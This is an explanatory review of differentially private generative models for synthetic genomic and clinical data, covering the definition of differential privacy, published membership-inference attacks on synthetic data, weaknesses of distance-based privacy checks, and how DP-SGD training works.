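# Differentially private deep generative models for synthetic genomic and clinical data

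## What is synthetic patient data, and what does differential privacy promise?

Synthetic patient data are artificial records generated by a statistical model fitted to real patients' records. A synthetic record has the same fields as a real one, such as an age, a diagnosis or a set of gene measurements, but does not describe a real person. Hospitals and research consortia want to share these records with outside researchers instead of the originals. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical condition on the procedure that generates the synthetic records. It limits how much the result can depend on any one person's data.

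Medical researchers want to share data because studies often collect samples at several centres and have to pool them, and because other groups need the data to check published results. Oestreich, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy considerations for sharing genomics data*, add that machine learning in genomics often needs far more samples than a single study can collect. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, list the UN, the Royal Society and the OECD as backers of synthetic data, and mention feasibility studies by the European Commission on health data.

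### The kinds of data

A single nucleotide polymorphism (SNP) is a position in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. People carry two copies of nearly every position, so analysts code a SNP as 0, 1 or 2 for the number of copies with the less common letter. SNPs that lie close together tend to pass from parent to child as a block, and the resulting correlation between them is called linkage disequilibrium (LD).

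Bulk RNA sequencing (RNA-seq) measures gene expression (how active each gene is) by counting RNA transcripts across the many cells in a sample. It yields one number per gene, or roughly 20,000 per patient counting only protein-coding genes. Drugs, infections, stress and the patient's DNA all affect these numbers.

Clinical tables have one row per patient or hospital admission and mix measurements, categories, dates and missing values. Clinical notes are free text, in which a name or an unusual life event can appear anywhere. Medical images, such as chest X-rays or microscope slides, are grids of thousands to millions of pixels.

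### Why removing names is not enough

The traditional way to share such data is to delete names, addresses and identity numbers and release the rest, but what remains is often unique to one person. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex were together enough to single out 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census. Sweeney also found the health record of the governor of Massachusetts in a supposedly anonymous release, and mailed it to him. She identified it by matching the release with the public voter register, as Dwork and Roth (2013) explain in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. A detailed medical history has many more than three fields, and each one narrows the set of people it could describe.

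An attacker may not even need to find a patient's row to learn about their diagnosis. Dwork and Roth give the example of someone who sees a neighbour enter an urgent care centre on a certain day. If that day's records list only a handful of diagnoses, that person can narrow the neighbour's diagnosis to one of those few.

Genomes pose a greater privacy risk. Oestreich and colleagues cite a result that 30 to 80 independent SNPs can identify a person, and a research dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of SNPs. A leaked genome also exposes relatives who never consented. Investigators caught the "Golden State Killer" through distant relatives who had uploaded their DNA to consumer databases. Removing the sensitive parts of a genome does not reliably protect privacy. James Watson published his genome without the gene APOE, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but other researchers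 soon showed that the remaining SNPs could reveal his risk through LD.

Gene expression data can be used to infer people's genotypes, though public archives have shared it openly on the assumption that it is relatively safe. Schadt and colleagues did this in 2012, using positions in the genome that influence the activity of particular genes. Later reviewers judged the practical threat low, partly because laboratories used incompatible measuring platforms. Oestreich and colleagues consider that argument weaker now that most laboratories have moved to RNA-seq.

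### How a generator produces a record

A deep generative model is a neural network that turns random numbers into new records resembling its training data. The common designs differ mainly in how they are trained.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. During training, the encoder compresses each real record into a short list of numbers, the latent variables, and the decoder tries to rebuild the record from that list. Training also pushes the lists towards a standard bell curve. *Deep Generative Models, Synthetic Tabular Data, and Differential Privacy* (Hassan, Salomone and Mengersen, 2023) explains that the VAE generates a record by drawing a new list from that curve and passing it to the decoder. The decoder returns a distribution for each field, such as a mean and a spread for blood pressure, or the chances of 0, 1 and 2 for a SNP. The synthetic record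 is a draw from those distributions.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, turns random numbers directly into a record, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell real records from generated ones. Training then adjusts the generator's weights to make the discriminator wrong more often. The two networks train in turn until, if training succeeds, the discriminator does little better than guessing. After that, only the generator is needed to produce synthetic records.

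To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to real records in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to estimate the noise at each level. The trained model generates a new record by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. For clinical notes, researchers mostly use language models, which write one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the text so far.

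None of these designs prevents the network from reproducing the record of a patient it trained on, so that protection has to be added separately.

### The definition of differential privacy

Exact answers to questions about large groups can reveal information about one person. Dwork and Roth give the example of asking a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second count from the first shows whether X has the trait.

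Randomness can prevent this, as survey researchers knew in 1965. In randomised response, a person uses coin flips to answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. Someone whose true answer is yes is then only three times as likely to say "yes" as someone whose true answer is no. Nobody can be sure of an individual's true answer, but a researcher with many responses can still estimate the overall proportion.

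Differential privacy generalises that factor of three. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For a generator, M is the whole training procedure and its output is the trained network. The probabilities come from the randomness inside M and involve no assumption about the patients. When δ is 0, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without it. Randomised response has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A positive δ allows a small departure from the e^ε limit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping δ below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset, because an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen patient's full record can satisfy the definition with δ of about 1/n.

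"Neighbouring" datasets differ in one unit, and the meaning of ε depends on what that unit is. Under the add-or-remove definition, D′ has one unit more or fewer than D. Under the replace-one definition, D′ is the same size as D, but one unit has different contents. Ponomareva and colleagues treat a replace-one guarantee as roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε, because replacing a unit amounts to removing one and adding another.

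The unit of privacy may be one record, one patient with all their records, or one family. If a patient has five admissions in the table, a record-level ε of 1 becomes an ε of 5 for that patient, and δ grows as well. Genomic data adds a complication because a patient's relatives may be in the same dataset. Two models reported with ε = 1 may therefore give patients quite different protection.

### Noise, composition and post-processing

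The basic tool for satisfying the definition is the Gaussian mechanism. Take a calculation f on the data and find its sensitivity Δ, the furthest its result can move between neighbouring datasets. Then add bell-curve noise with standard deviation

Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

which gives (ε, δ)-DP for ε below 1. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many patients carry a certain variant. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so Δ = 1. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the noise has a standard deviation of about 9.7 patients. It is the same 9.7 whether the cohort has 50 patients or 50,000, so it would ruin the first count and barely affect the second. DP-SGD, the usual method for training a network with DP, applies this mechanism over and over.

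Repetition has a price, which composition theorems calculate. The simplest one adds up the εs and the δs of all the steps. A tighter one says that k steps, each (ε, δ)-DP, are together (ε̃, kδ + δ̃)-DP, where

ε̃ = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ̃))

and δ̃ is a small extra allowance that the analyst chooses. For a thousand steps with ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total of 10. The tighter formula gives about 1.6, at the cost of an extra 10⁻⁵ in δ. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, later worked out the best possible bound of this type. If the steps use separate groups of patients, such as two hospitals with no patients in common, the costs do not add up at all, and the larger of the two applies.

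DP is convenient for synthetic data because of its post-processing property, which means that any further computation g that uses only M's output keeps the same privacy guarantee. The result g(M(D)) falls in a set T exactly when M(D) falls among the outputs that g maps into T, and the definition already bounds the probability of that event with the same ε and δ. If g is random, the argument holds for each outcome of its randomness and hence on average.

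Drawing a synthetic record from a trained generator is a computation of this kind. It uses only the network's weights and fresh random numbers, without going back to the patient data. So a hospital that has trained its generator with DP can publish the generator itself, ten synthetic records, or ten million, and the guarantee keeps the same ε and δ whatever analysis recipients run. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that publishing only the records gives an attacker less information than publishing the model.

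The exemption no longer applies once anyone uses the real data again. Fine-tuning the generator on that data uses up more of the privacy budget, as Ganev and De Cristofaro note, and so does publishing a score computed by comparing synthetic patients with real ones.

### What ε means for an attacker

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a given person's data was in the training set. If the dataset contains only HIV patients, confirming that a person is in it reveals their diagnosis. The DP guarantee applies even to an attacker who knows every other record and only has to decide whether the dataset was D, which includes the person, or D′, which does not.

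By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the release are the prior odds times the ratio Pr[output | D] / Pr[output | D′]. With δ = 0 that ratio is at most e^ε. If the attacker started at even odds, the odds afterwards are at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1 this is 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. At ε = 4 it is 54.6/55.6, or about 98%. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) gives the same limit as 1/(1 + e^−ε). The limit depends heavily on the prior odds. An attacker who starts out 1% sure can become at most 2.7% sure at ε = 1, and about 36% sure at ε = 4.

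Another way to measure success is to fix how often the attacker wrongly accuses someone who was not in the data (the false positive rate, FPR) and ask how many true members the attack can then catch (the true positive rate, TPR). Kairouz and colleagues prove that (ε, δ)-DP is equivalent to a pair of inequalities on an attacker's errors. Rewritten as limits on the TPR, they are

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

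TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε · (1 − δ − FPR).

Both must hold, so the smaller value is the cap. (*That which we call private* (2019) uses the bound e^ε · FPR + δ to limit membership attacks on trained models.) Take an FPR of 10% and δ near 0. At ε = 1 the bounds are 2.72 × 0.1 = 27% and 1 − 0.9/2.72 = 67%, so the attack catches at most 27% of members. At ε = 4 the product 54.6 × 0.1 exceeds 1 and restricts nothing, which leaves 1 − 0.9/54.6, or about 98%. The same arithmetic gives these limits for other values:

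| ε | Highest belief from even odds | Highest TPR at 10% FPR | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Ponomareva and colleagues report that practitioners regard an ε below 10 as reasonable and one below 1 as strong. Judging by the table, the theorem alone rules out almost nothing at ε = 8. Cyffers argues that the worst case is usually far more pessimistic than the real one, and illustrates this by extending randomised response to a choice among 3,790 emoji. With an ε of ln 3, the answer is wrong 99.92% of the time, and giving the true answer 75% of the time corresponds to an ε of about 9.3. This seems a fair point about how to read large values of ε, but it means that protection at those values depends on how weak real attackers are, which only measured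 attacks can show.

Describing δ as the probability that the ε limit fails, as people often do, is slightly too generous. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a slightly larger ε′, the ratio stays within e^ε′ except with probability at most δ(1 + e^−ε′)/(1 − e^(ε−ε′)). For ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε′ = 1.1, that probability is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, so an attacker who starts at even odds stays at or below about 75% in all but about one release in 7,000. In the paper's simulations of the Gaussian mechanism, the limits on an attacker's belief failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theory allows.

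### What differential privacy does not hide

DP limits what a release reveals because a person took part. It does not hide facts about the population, which researchers would learn with or without that person. The standard example from Dwork and Roth is a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but they would have risen even if the smoker had not taken part.

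This distinction came up in a dispute over the 2020 US census. Researchers found that they could predict people's ethnicity from surname and address as accurately with census data released with DP as with the older data, and concluded that the privacy protection might be deficient. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, 2021) replied that such a prediction applies a population-level pattern to a person and discloses nothing about that person's census form. Patients may find this distinction less reassuring. From a DP generator that reproduces LD well, anyone could learn how APOE correlates with its neighbours and apply that knowledge to Watson's published genome. DP permits this because the inference doesn't require Watson's own data to have been in the training set.

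### Fidelity and utility

A generator that ignored its training data and output random numbers would be perfectly private but useless, so synthetic data also needs measures of quality. Fidelity is how closely the distribution of the synthetic data matches that of the real data. It can be measured by comparing the average of each variable, the correlations between pairs of genes, or the LD between SNPs. Utility is how well a task or analysis on the synthetic data reproduces the result from real data. A dataset that does well on one measure may do poorly on another. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that synthetic images may look good but train a poor classifier, and that data good enough for general trends may give wrong answers in a hypothesis test.

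The most common test of utility is train-on-synthetic, test-on-real. To see whether synthetic admissions can support a model that predicts death in hospital, for example, a researcher would:

1. Split the real patients into a training set and a test set, keeping all of a patient's records on the same side.
2. Train the generator on the training set only, and sample synthetic patients from it.
3. Train the prediction model on the synthetic patients.
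4. Measure its accuracy on the real test set.
5. Train the same kind of model on the real training set, and measure it on the same test set.

The gap between the two accuracies is the accuracy lost by using synthetic data. To separate the loss due to privacy from the loss due to imperfect modelling, the researcher can repeat the procedure with a generator trained without DP. The test patients' privacy also needs consideration, because the generator's guarantee does not cover them and the published accuracy is calculated from their real records.

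## Why is synthetic data not private by itself?

A generator's weights depend on every patient in its training set, and so do the records it produces, although companies that sell synthetic data often present it as free of personal data. Geneticists found the same problem in 2008 with a much simpler kind of release, tables of averages.

### Finding one person in a table of averages

A genome-wide association study looks for SNPs that are more common in people with a disease than in people without it. Many published only allele frequencies (how common each DNA letter was at each SNP among all participants), partly to hide individual genotypes. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that these frequencies can reveal whether a particular person took part.

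The attacker needs the person's genotype, the study's frequencies, and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. At SNP j, let Y be the person's own frequency (0, 0.5 or 1), M the study's and Pop the reference population's. The attacker computes

D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|,

which is positive when the person is closer to the study than to the reference population. A t-test then combines all s SNPs:

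T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s).

For someone who was not in the study, D averages about zero. A participant's genotype shifts each of the study's frequencies slightly towards itself, which makes T positive.

Each participant has only a tiny effect on the study's frequencies. In a study of 1,000 people, if 30% of copies of a SNP carry the letter in question, one participant moves that frequency by about 0.03 percentage points on average, while chance moves it by about 1 point. But chance moves some frequencies towards the participant's genotype and others away from it, so its effect largely cancels out over many SNPs, while the participant's own effect does not. With 50,000 independent SNPs, T is about 6, which would almost never happen by chance. In Homer and colleagues' simulations, 50,000 SNPs were also enough to detect a person who made up 0.1% of the group.

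They also tested the method in the laboratory on mixed DNA. In mixtures of DNA from 41 to 231 people, it identified every contributor and nobody else. In two-person mixtures, it also flagged the contributors' relatives, so an attacker could detect someone from a parent's genotype.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded by moving summary results from open to controlled access. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, also stopped endorsing open access, according to *Ethical and legal implications of whole genome and whole exome sequencing*. In November 2018, NIH reopened the summary results of most studies. NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* explains that the agency knew of no use of the attack outside research meant to demonstrate it. NIH kept extra protection for some studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatising traits.

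The same test applies to a synthetic genotype dataset, because anyone can count its allele frequencies. The more closely a generator reproduces the frequencies of its training set, the more the synthetic data retains each participant's effect on those frequencies.

### How an attack on synthetic data works

Homer and colleagues knew in advance what trace a participant would leave. With a neural network this is much harder to work out, so attackers find it by experiment, using generators of their own called shadow models. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, describe a version that needs only the published synthetic records and no access to the hospital's generator. The attacker has the target's record, knows the training algorithm and the size of the datasets, and holds a reference dataset of similar patients. The attacker would then:

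1. Draw several training sets from the reference dataset.
2. Train a generator on each one, sample synthetic datasets from it, and label them "out".
3. Add the target's record to each of the same training sets, train again, and label the new synthetic datasets "in".
4. Reduce every synthetic dataset to a short list of features, such as the mean of each column, the count of each category, or the correlations between columns.
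5. Train a classifier to tell "in" from "out" using these features.
6. Apply the classifier to the synthetic dataset that the hospital published.

To measure how well this works, researchers also take the hospital's role and train more generators, some with the target in the training data and some without. They then count how often the classifier is right.

### Six generators for genotypes

Oprisanu, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2021) applied this attack to genotypes in *On Utility and Privacy in Synthetic Genomic Data*. They used 1,000 SNPs from chromosome 13 in three groups: 117 Utah residents of European ancestry and 120 Han Chinese people from Beijing, both from HapMap, and 2,504 people from 26 populations in the 1000 Genomes Project.

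Oprisanu and colleagues trained none of their six generators with DP, and knew of no DP generator for genomic data at the time. The simplest, the recombination model, has no neural network and builds new sequences using known rates at which neighbouring stretches of DNA separate when parents pass them on. The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a small two-layer network that learns which values tend to occur together. The next two are a plain GAN and a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), which has a different training objective and a larger network. The last two are hybrids, an RBM and a GAN trained on real genotypes plus extra ones from the recombination model.

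The measure of fidelity was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the real and synthetic values. It runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

Their measure of privacy, called privacy gain, is (1 − a)/2, where a is the attacker's success rate. A gain of 0 means that the synthetic data exposes the target as much as the real data would. A gain of 0.25 means that the attacker does no better than guessing, and 0.5 is the maximum. They attacked ten randomly chosen people in each dataset, with ten different training sets for each person. They left out the plain GAN and its hybrid because the data these models produced was too poor in quality to be worth protecting.

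| Generator | Allele frequency distance, Utah | Allele frequency distance, 1000 Genomes | LD distance, Utah | LD distance, 1000 Genomes | Utah tests with gain below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination model | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 94–99% |
| RBM | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 96–98% |
| RBM hybrid | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.38 | at most 48% |
| WGAN | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.53 | at most 50% |
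| GAN | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.86 | not attacked |
| GAN hybrid | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.91 | not attacked |

The last column is for logistic regression, the most effective of the three classifiers tried, and its ranges cover different sets of features. Guessing would also put about half of the tests below 0.25, so only figures well above 50% are evidence of a leak.

In the small groups, the recombination model preserved the statistics best overall but exposed nearly everyone. The Beijing results were similar, with a gain below 0.25 in 96–99% of tests. The RBM leaked just as much in the Utah group even though its data was poor, so low fidelity does not guarantee privacy. The WGAN is harder to explain as a simple trade-off between fidelity and privacy, because its data was fairly faithful in the Utah group and the attack did no better than chance overall. Even there, Oprisanu and colleagues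 found combinations of person and training set with a gain well below 0.25.

More training data helped protect privacy. On 1000 Genomes, the attacks targeted only the RBM, the most faithful generator there, and 43–50% of tests fell below 0.25 with logistic regression, about what guessing would give. Most attacks on an invented extreme outlier, who had the rarer letter at every position, also came out close to guessing.

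An attacker may not need the whole genotype. In another test, the attacker knew only 50 of the target's 1,000 SNPs and filled in the rest with the recombination model. When the synthetic data came from that same model, the attack with the best features still beat guessing for about 90% of the Utah targets.

### Who is exposed?

Stadler and colleagues looked at which patients are at risk. They trained three generators without DP on samples of 1,000 records from Texas hospital discharges and from Adult, a US census dataset. In each dataset, they attacked five randomly chosen records and five outliers, such as patients with very high charges or an unusually severe illness. They measured privacy gain on a different scale from the later genomic study, as 1 minus the difference between the attack's true and false positive rates, so 1 means that the attacker learns nothing.

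The random records had gains close to 1. In the Texas data, four of the five outliers had an average gain below 0.8 when the attack used simple column statistics. For one of them, the gain was below 0.005 with CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables, which means the attacker was almost always right about whether that patient was in the data.

It was also hard to predict which outliers were at risk. The generator IndHist draws each column independently, so it should lose the correlations between columns. On the Adult data, its lowest gain was 0.64 when the attack used simple column statistics. When the attack used correlations instead, the lowest gain fell below 0.32, and a different person was the most exposed. A hospital would have to guess both which features an attacker will use and which of them the generator preserves.

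Stadler and colleagues also tested a traditional procedure that removes rows with rare values, caps extreme numbers and ensures that each record shares its demographic details with others. Its protection was more predictable than that of synthetic data, but it was not always safer. Synthetic data from a Bayesian network better protected three outliers whom the traditional procedure had left badly exposed. For another outlier, whom the procedure had protected completely, the privacy gain fell to 0.62 with the synthetic data.

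Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data*, reply that this experiment exaggerates the attacker's success. The samples were so small that the "out" datasets contained no comparable outliers, so the classifier could succeed by detecting that some patient with enormous charges was present, without identifying the target. When Sarmin and colleagues put a similar outlier into the "out" datasets during testing, the classifier often misidentified that person as the target, and the measured privacy gain rose significantly. This objection is good where the population contains several similar patients, but not where the target is the only one of their kind.

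Sarmin and colleagues also dispute a finding that two DP generators exceeded their stated privacy limits, attributing the result to the same mismatch between datasets. This explanation seems wrong, because the DP inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, however unusual the added patient is. Stadler and colleagues had traced much of the excess to software that read each column's range and categories directly from the real data.

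### Why distance to the closest record is a poor test

Training shadow models takes a lot of compute, so many developers use a less demanding check called distance to closest record. They measure the distance from each synthetic record to its nearest training record, then do the same for a holdout set of real patients whose records were not used to train the generator. They compare the two sets of distances at a low percentile, usually the 5th. The dataset passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the holdout records are. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes this kind of percentile comparison as common in practice. Developers often also count exact copies and compute the ratio between the distances to the nearest and second-nearest records.

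Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed twelve companies that sell synthetic data and found that five did not offer DP and relied on checks of this kind. They then constructed datasets that pass all three tests but are plainly not private. One is an exact copy of the holdout set, which passes because its distances are identical to the holdout set's. Another contains every outlier in the training data, imperceptibly altered, plus very many copies of one harmless record. The copies are so numerous that they determine the percentile, which hides the outliers.

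Deleting synthetic records that are too close to real ones can make the data less private. In a two-dimensional example, the deletions left visible holes around the real outliers, so anyone could see where those outliers lay.

These datasets are artificial, but ordinary generators fail in the same way. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (*The DCR Delusion*, 2025) generated more than 10,000 datasets using three older generators and three data sources. In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed all the distance tests, yet shadow-model attacks succeeded against many of the records. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the attack scores a dataset made with the target record higher than one made without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

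The most exposed person had an AUC of 0.94 because they were the only one in the Adult data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when CTGAN trained on this person's record, and in none of them when it did not. The distance test missed this because one field out of fifteen hardly changes the distance between two records. The synthetic records with that value were not the closest ones to the target.

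Diffusion models did no better. Yao and colleagues trained ten generators with each of two diffusion methods for tabular data, and all twenty synthetic datasets passed the distance test. For most of these datasets, an attacker who saw only synthetic data could identify more than 5% of the training records tested without misidentifying any of the 200 records that were not used in training. A larger average distance did not mean a weaker attack.

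Publishing the scores creates a further risk. Some vendors let customers check any synthetic dataset against the real data, including one they have edited. An attacker can submit a dataset once unchanged and once with the target's record added. If the number of exact matches goes up, the target was in the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro extended this idea to reconstruct whole records, and recovered 78–100% of the outliers in the training data. Training the generator with DP did not stop the attack, because the scores came from the real records without noise. The attack needs thousands of queries, though, so it does not threaten a hospital that publishes one file and no scores.

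### How likely is a real attack?

Almost all these attacks assume that the attacker already has the target's record, and most also assume a good reference dataset and knowledge of the generator. Someone with a patient's complete hospital record has little left to learn beyond which study the patient was in. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* raises the same objection for genetics, arguing that stealing a genome is not easy and may be a worse breach than anything the attack reveals. Oestreich and colleagues think getting a genome is easier than people assume, since an attacker could send DNA from a discarded coffee cup to a consumer sequencing company. The haplotype paper's own method does not require the target's genome. It uses only summary statistics to detect whether a dataset contains a rare haplotype, a run of variants inherited together.

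The average risk looks low. Stadler and colleagues found that randomly chosen patients were nearly safe, and when Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 records in one dataset, the AUC was below 0.6 for 800 of them and 0.8 or more for 54. NIH's statement that it knew of no real attack is also some evidence of low risk, though a successful attacker would have no reason to announce the attack and the victim might never find out.

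A low average risk is not enough for a hospital if patients with rare conditions remain at risk. The hospital could look for these patients by attacking its own synthetic data before release, but this can take a lot of computation. Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 shadow models for each target. A failed attack also does not rule out a better one, whereas a DP guarantee covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

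## How is a generator trained with differential privacy?

Researchers build differentially private generators in two main ways. They add noise while training a neural network, usually with DP-SGD, or they add noise to a set of counts and build synthetic records that match the noisy counts.

### One update of DP-SGD

Training a network means adjusting its parameters, often millions of them, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network models the data. Each patient's record has a gradient, a list of one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the loss on that record rises fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of patients, averages their gradients, moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times.

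Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, considered adding noise only to the finished network. They rejected the idea because nobody has a useful limit on how far one patient can move the final parameters, and noise large enough for the worst case would destroy the model. DP-SGD limits each patient's influence on every update instead. With N patients and an intended batch size of B, one update works like this:

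1. Include each patient in the batch independently with probability q = B/N.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each patient in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length and C is a fixed limit.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by B to get a noisy average.
6. Multiply the average by the learning rate η and subtract the result from the parameters.
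7. Add the privacy cost of this update to a running total, and stop when the budget runs out.

Step 3 shortens a gradient of length 5C to length C and leaves a gradient of length 0.3C unchanged. After clipping, adding or removing one patient changes the sum by at most C, however unusual the patient's record is. The update is therefore a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C. Clipping only the batch average, as non-private training sometimes does, would not be enough, because a single extreme patient could still determine the average's direction.

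For a patient-level guarantee, step 2 has to combine all of a patient's admissions into one gradient before clipping. Computing separate gradients takes much more time and memory than computing one for the whole batch (*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, 2025).

### Adding up the cost

A training run may need thousands of updates, so the accounting has to be tight. Most software uses Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, introduced partly because it suits Gaussian noise. Let P and Q be the distributions of the output with and without one patient. Their Rényi divergence of order α is

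D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q.

The Rényi divergence of order α is a kind of average of the ratio that the definition of DP limits, and a larger α gives more weight to the most revealing outputs. An algorithm satisfies (α, ρ)-RDP if this divergence is at most ρ for every pair of neighbouring datasets. When every patient's data is used in each update, one noisy update has ρ = α/(2σ²), and the ρs of successive updates add up.

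Random batches make each update much cheaper. At q = 0.01, a given patient is absent from 99% of the updates, and an attacker does not know which ones. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, show that the cost falls with the square of q. For small q it is roughly

α · q² · (e^(1/σ²) − 1) / 2

per update. Take q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 updates, which amounts to 100 passes through the data. Each update costs about 0.0000032α, so the total is 0.032α. To convert this to an ordinary guarantee, add ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) and choose the α that gives the smallest result. With δ = 10⁻⁵ the best choice is α = 20, which gives ε = 0.64 + 0.61 = 1.25.

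Abadi and colleagues reported an ε of 1.26 for the same settings, using an earlier form of this calculation called the moments accountant. The best general composition theorem available to them gave 9.34. *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* (Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz, 2023) recommends a newer conversion formula, which lowers the figure to about 1.0. The training run is identical in all three cases, so a difference in ε between two papers may come entirely from their accounting. The calculation also assumes that step 1 samples at random, but many programs, including Abadi and colleagues' own, shuffle the data and cut it into batches instead.

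### How large is the noise?

Suppose that B = 64, σ = 1 and the network has a million parameters. After division by B, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of C/64. The squared lengths add up over a million coordinates, so the whole noise vector has a length of about

σC · √1,000,000 / 64 = 15.6C.

The useful part of the update is the average of 64 vectors, each no longer than C, so it can't be longer than C either. Each update therefore moves the network at least 15 times as far in a random direction as in the useful one.

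Training can still make progress because almost all of this noise is at right angles to the signal. Along the signal's direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only C/64. The noise also points in a different direction at each update, so its total length over T updates grows with √T, while the total length of a steady signal grows with T. A steady signal of length 0.5C per update adds up to the same length as the accumulated noise after about 1,000 updates, since (15.6/0.5)² is about 980.

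The sideways movement does harm if it makes the network's output worse. On average, the noise in one update raises the loss by about

½ · η² · (σC/B)² · (sum of the curvatures of the loss in all directions).

Many directions in a large network hardly affect the loss, and these contribute almost nothing to the sum. Under the same formula, halving the learning rate η halves the gain from the signal but cuts the harm from the noise to a quarter. However, the network then needs more updates, and each one uses up some of the privacy budget.

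Abadi and colleagues' main theorem shows how the required noise depends on the other quantities. For T updates, σ has to grow in proportion to q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε. Because q is B/N, the noise in the averaged gradient of a network with d parameters has a length proportional to

C · √(d · T · ln(1/δ)) / (N · ε).

At the same ε, doubling the number of patients halves the noise, as does using a quarter of the parameters. With B = 64 and σ = 1, a thousand updates give an ε of about 1.4 for a hospital with 10,000 patients and about 16 for one with 1,000 (δ = 10⁻⁵ in both cases).

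The batch size cancels out of this formula, yet larger batches usually work better. One reason is that the theorem only holds when σ is not too small. The factor e^(1/σ²) − 1 in the privacy loss of an update is 0.06 at σ = 4, 1.7 at σ = 1 and 54 at σ = 0.5. A small batch needs a small σ to keep the averaged noise low, which increases the privacy loss disproportionately. A batch of 4,096 with σ = 1 would reduce the noise in the example from 15.6C to 0.24C. Larger batches also average out chance differences between patients, but they raise q, so they need a large dataset.

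The evidence on network size is mixed. Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues got better results from smaller networks in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (2022), but Abadi and colleagues found that adding units to a classifier did not reduce its accuracy. According to the curvature formula, extra parameters do little harm if the loss is nearly flat in their directions, which may explain the mixed results.

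The clipping limit C also involves a trade-off, because a low limit distorts the average gradient and a high one adds more noise, which is proportional to C. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Clipping most affects patients whom the model fits badly, so a generator may be slow to learn rare conditions.

DP-SGD can work well when data is plentiful. Abadi and colleagues trained a small classifier on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 90% at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without DP.

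### Noise in a VAE

DP-SGD trains a variational autoencoder as a single network, adding noise to the updates of both the encoder and the decoder. The loss for each patient depends only on that patient's record and the current parameters, so each patient has a well-defined gradient to clip.

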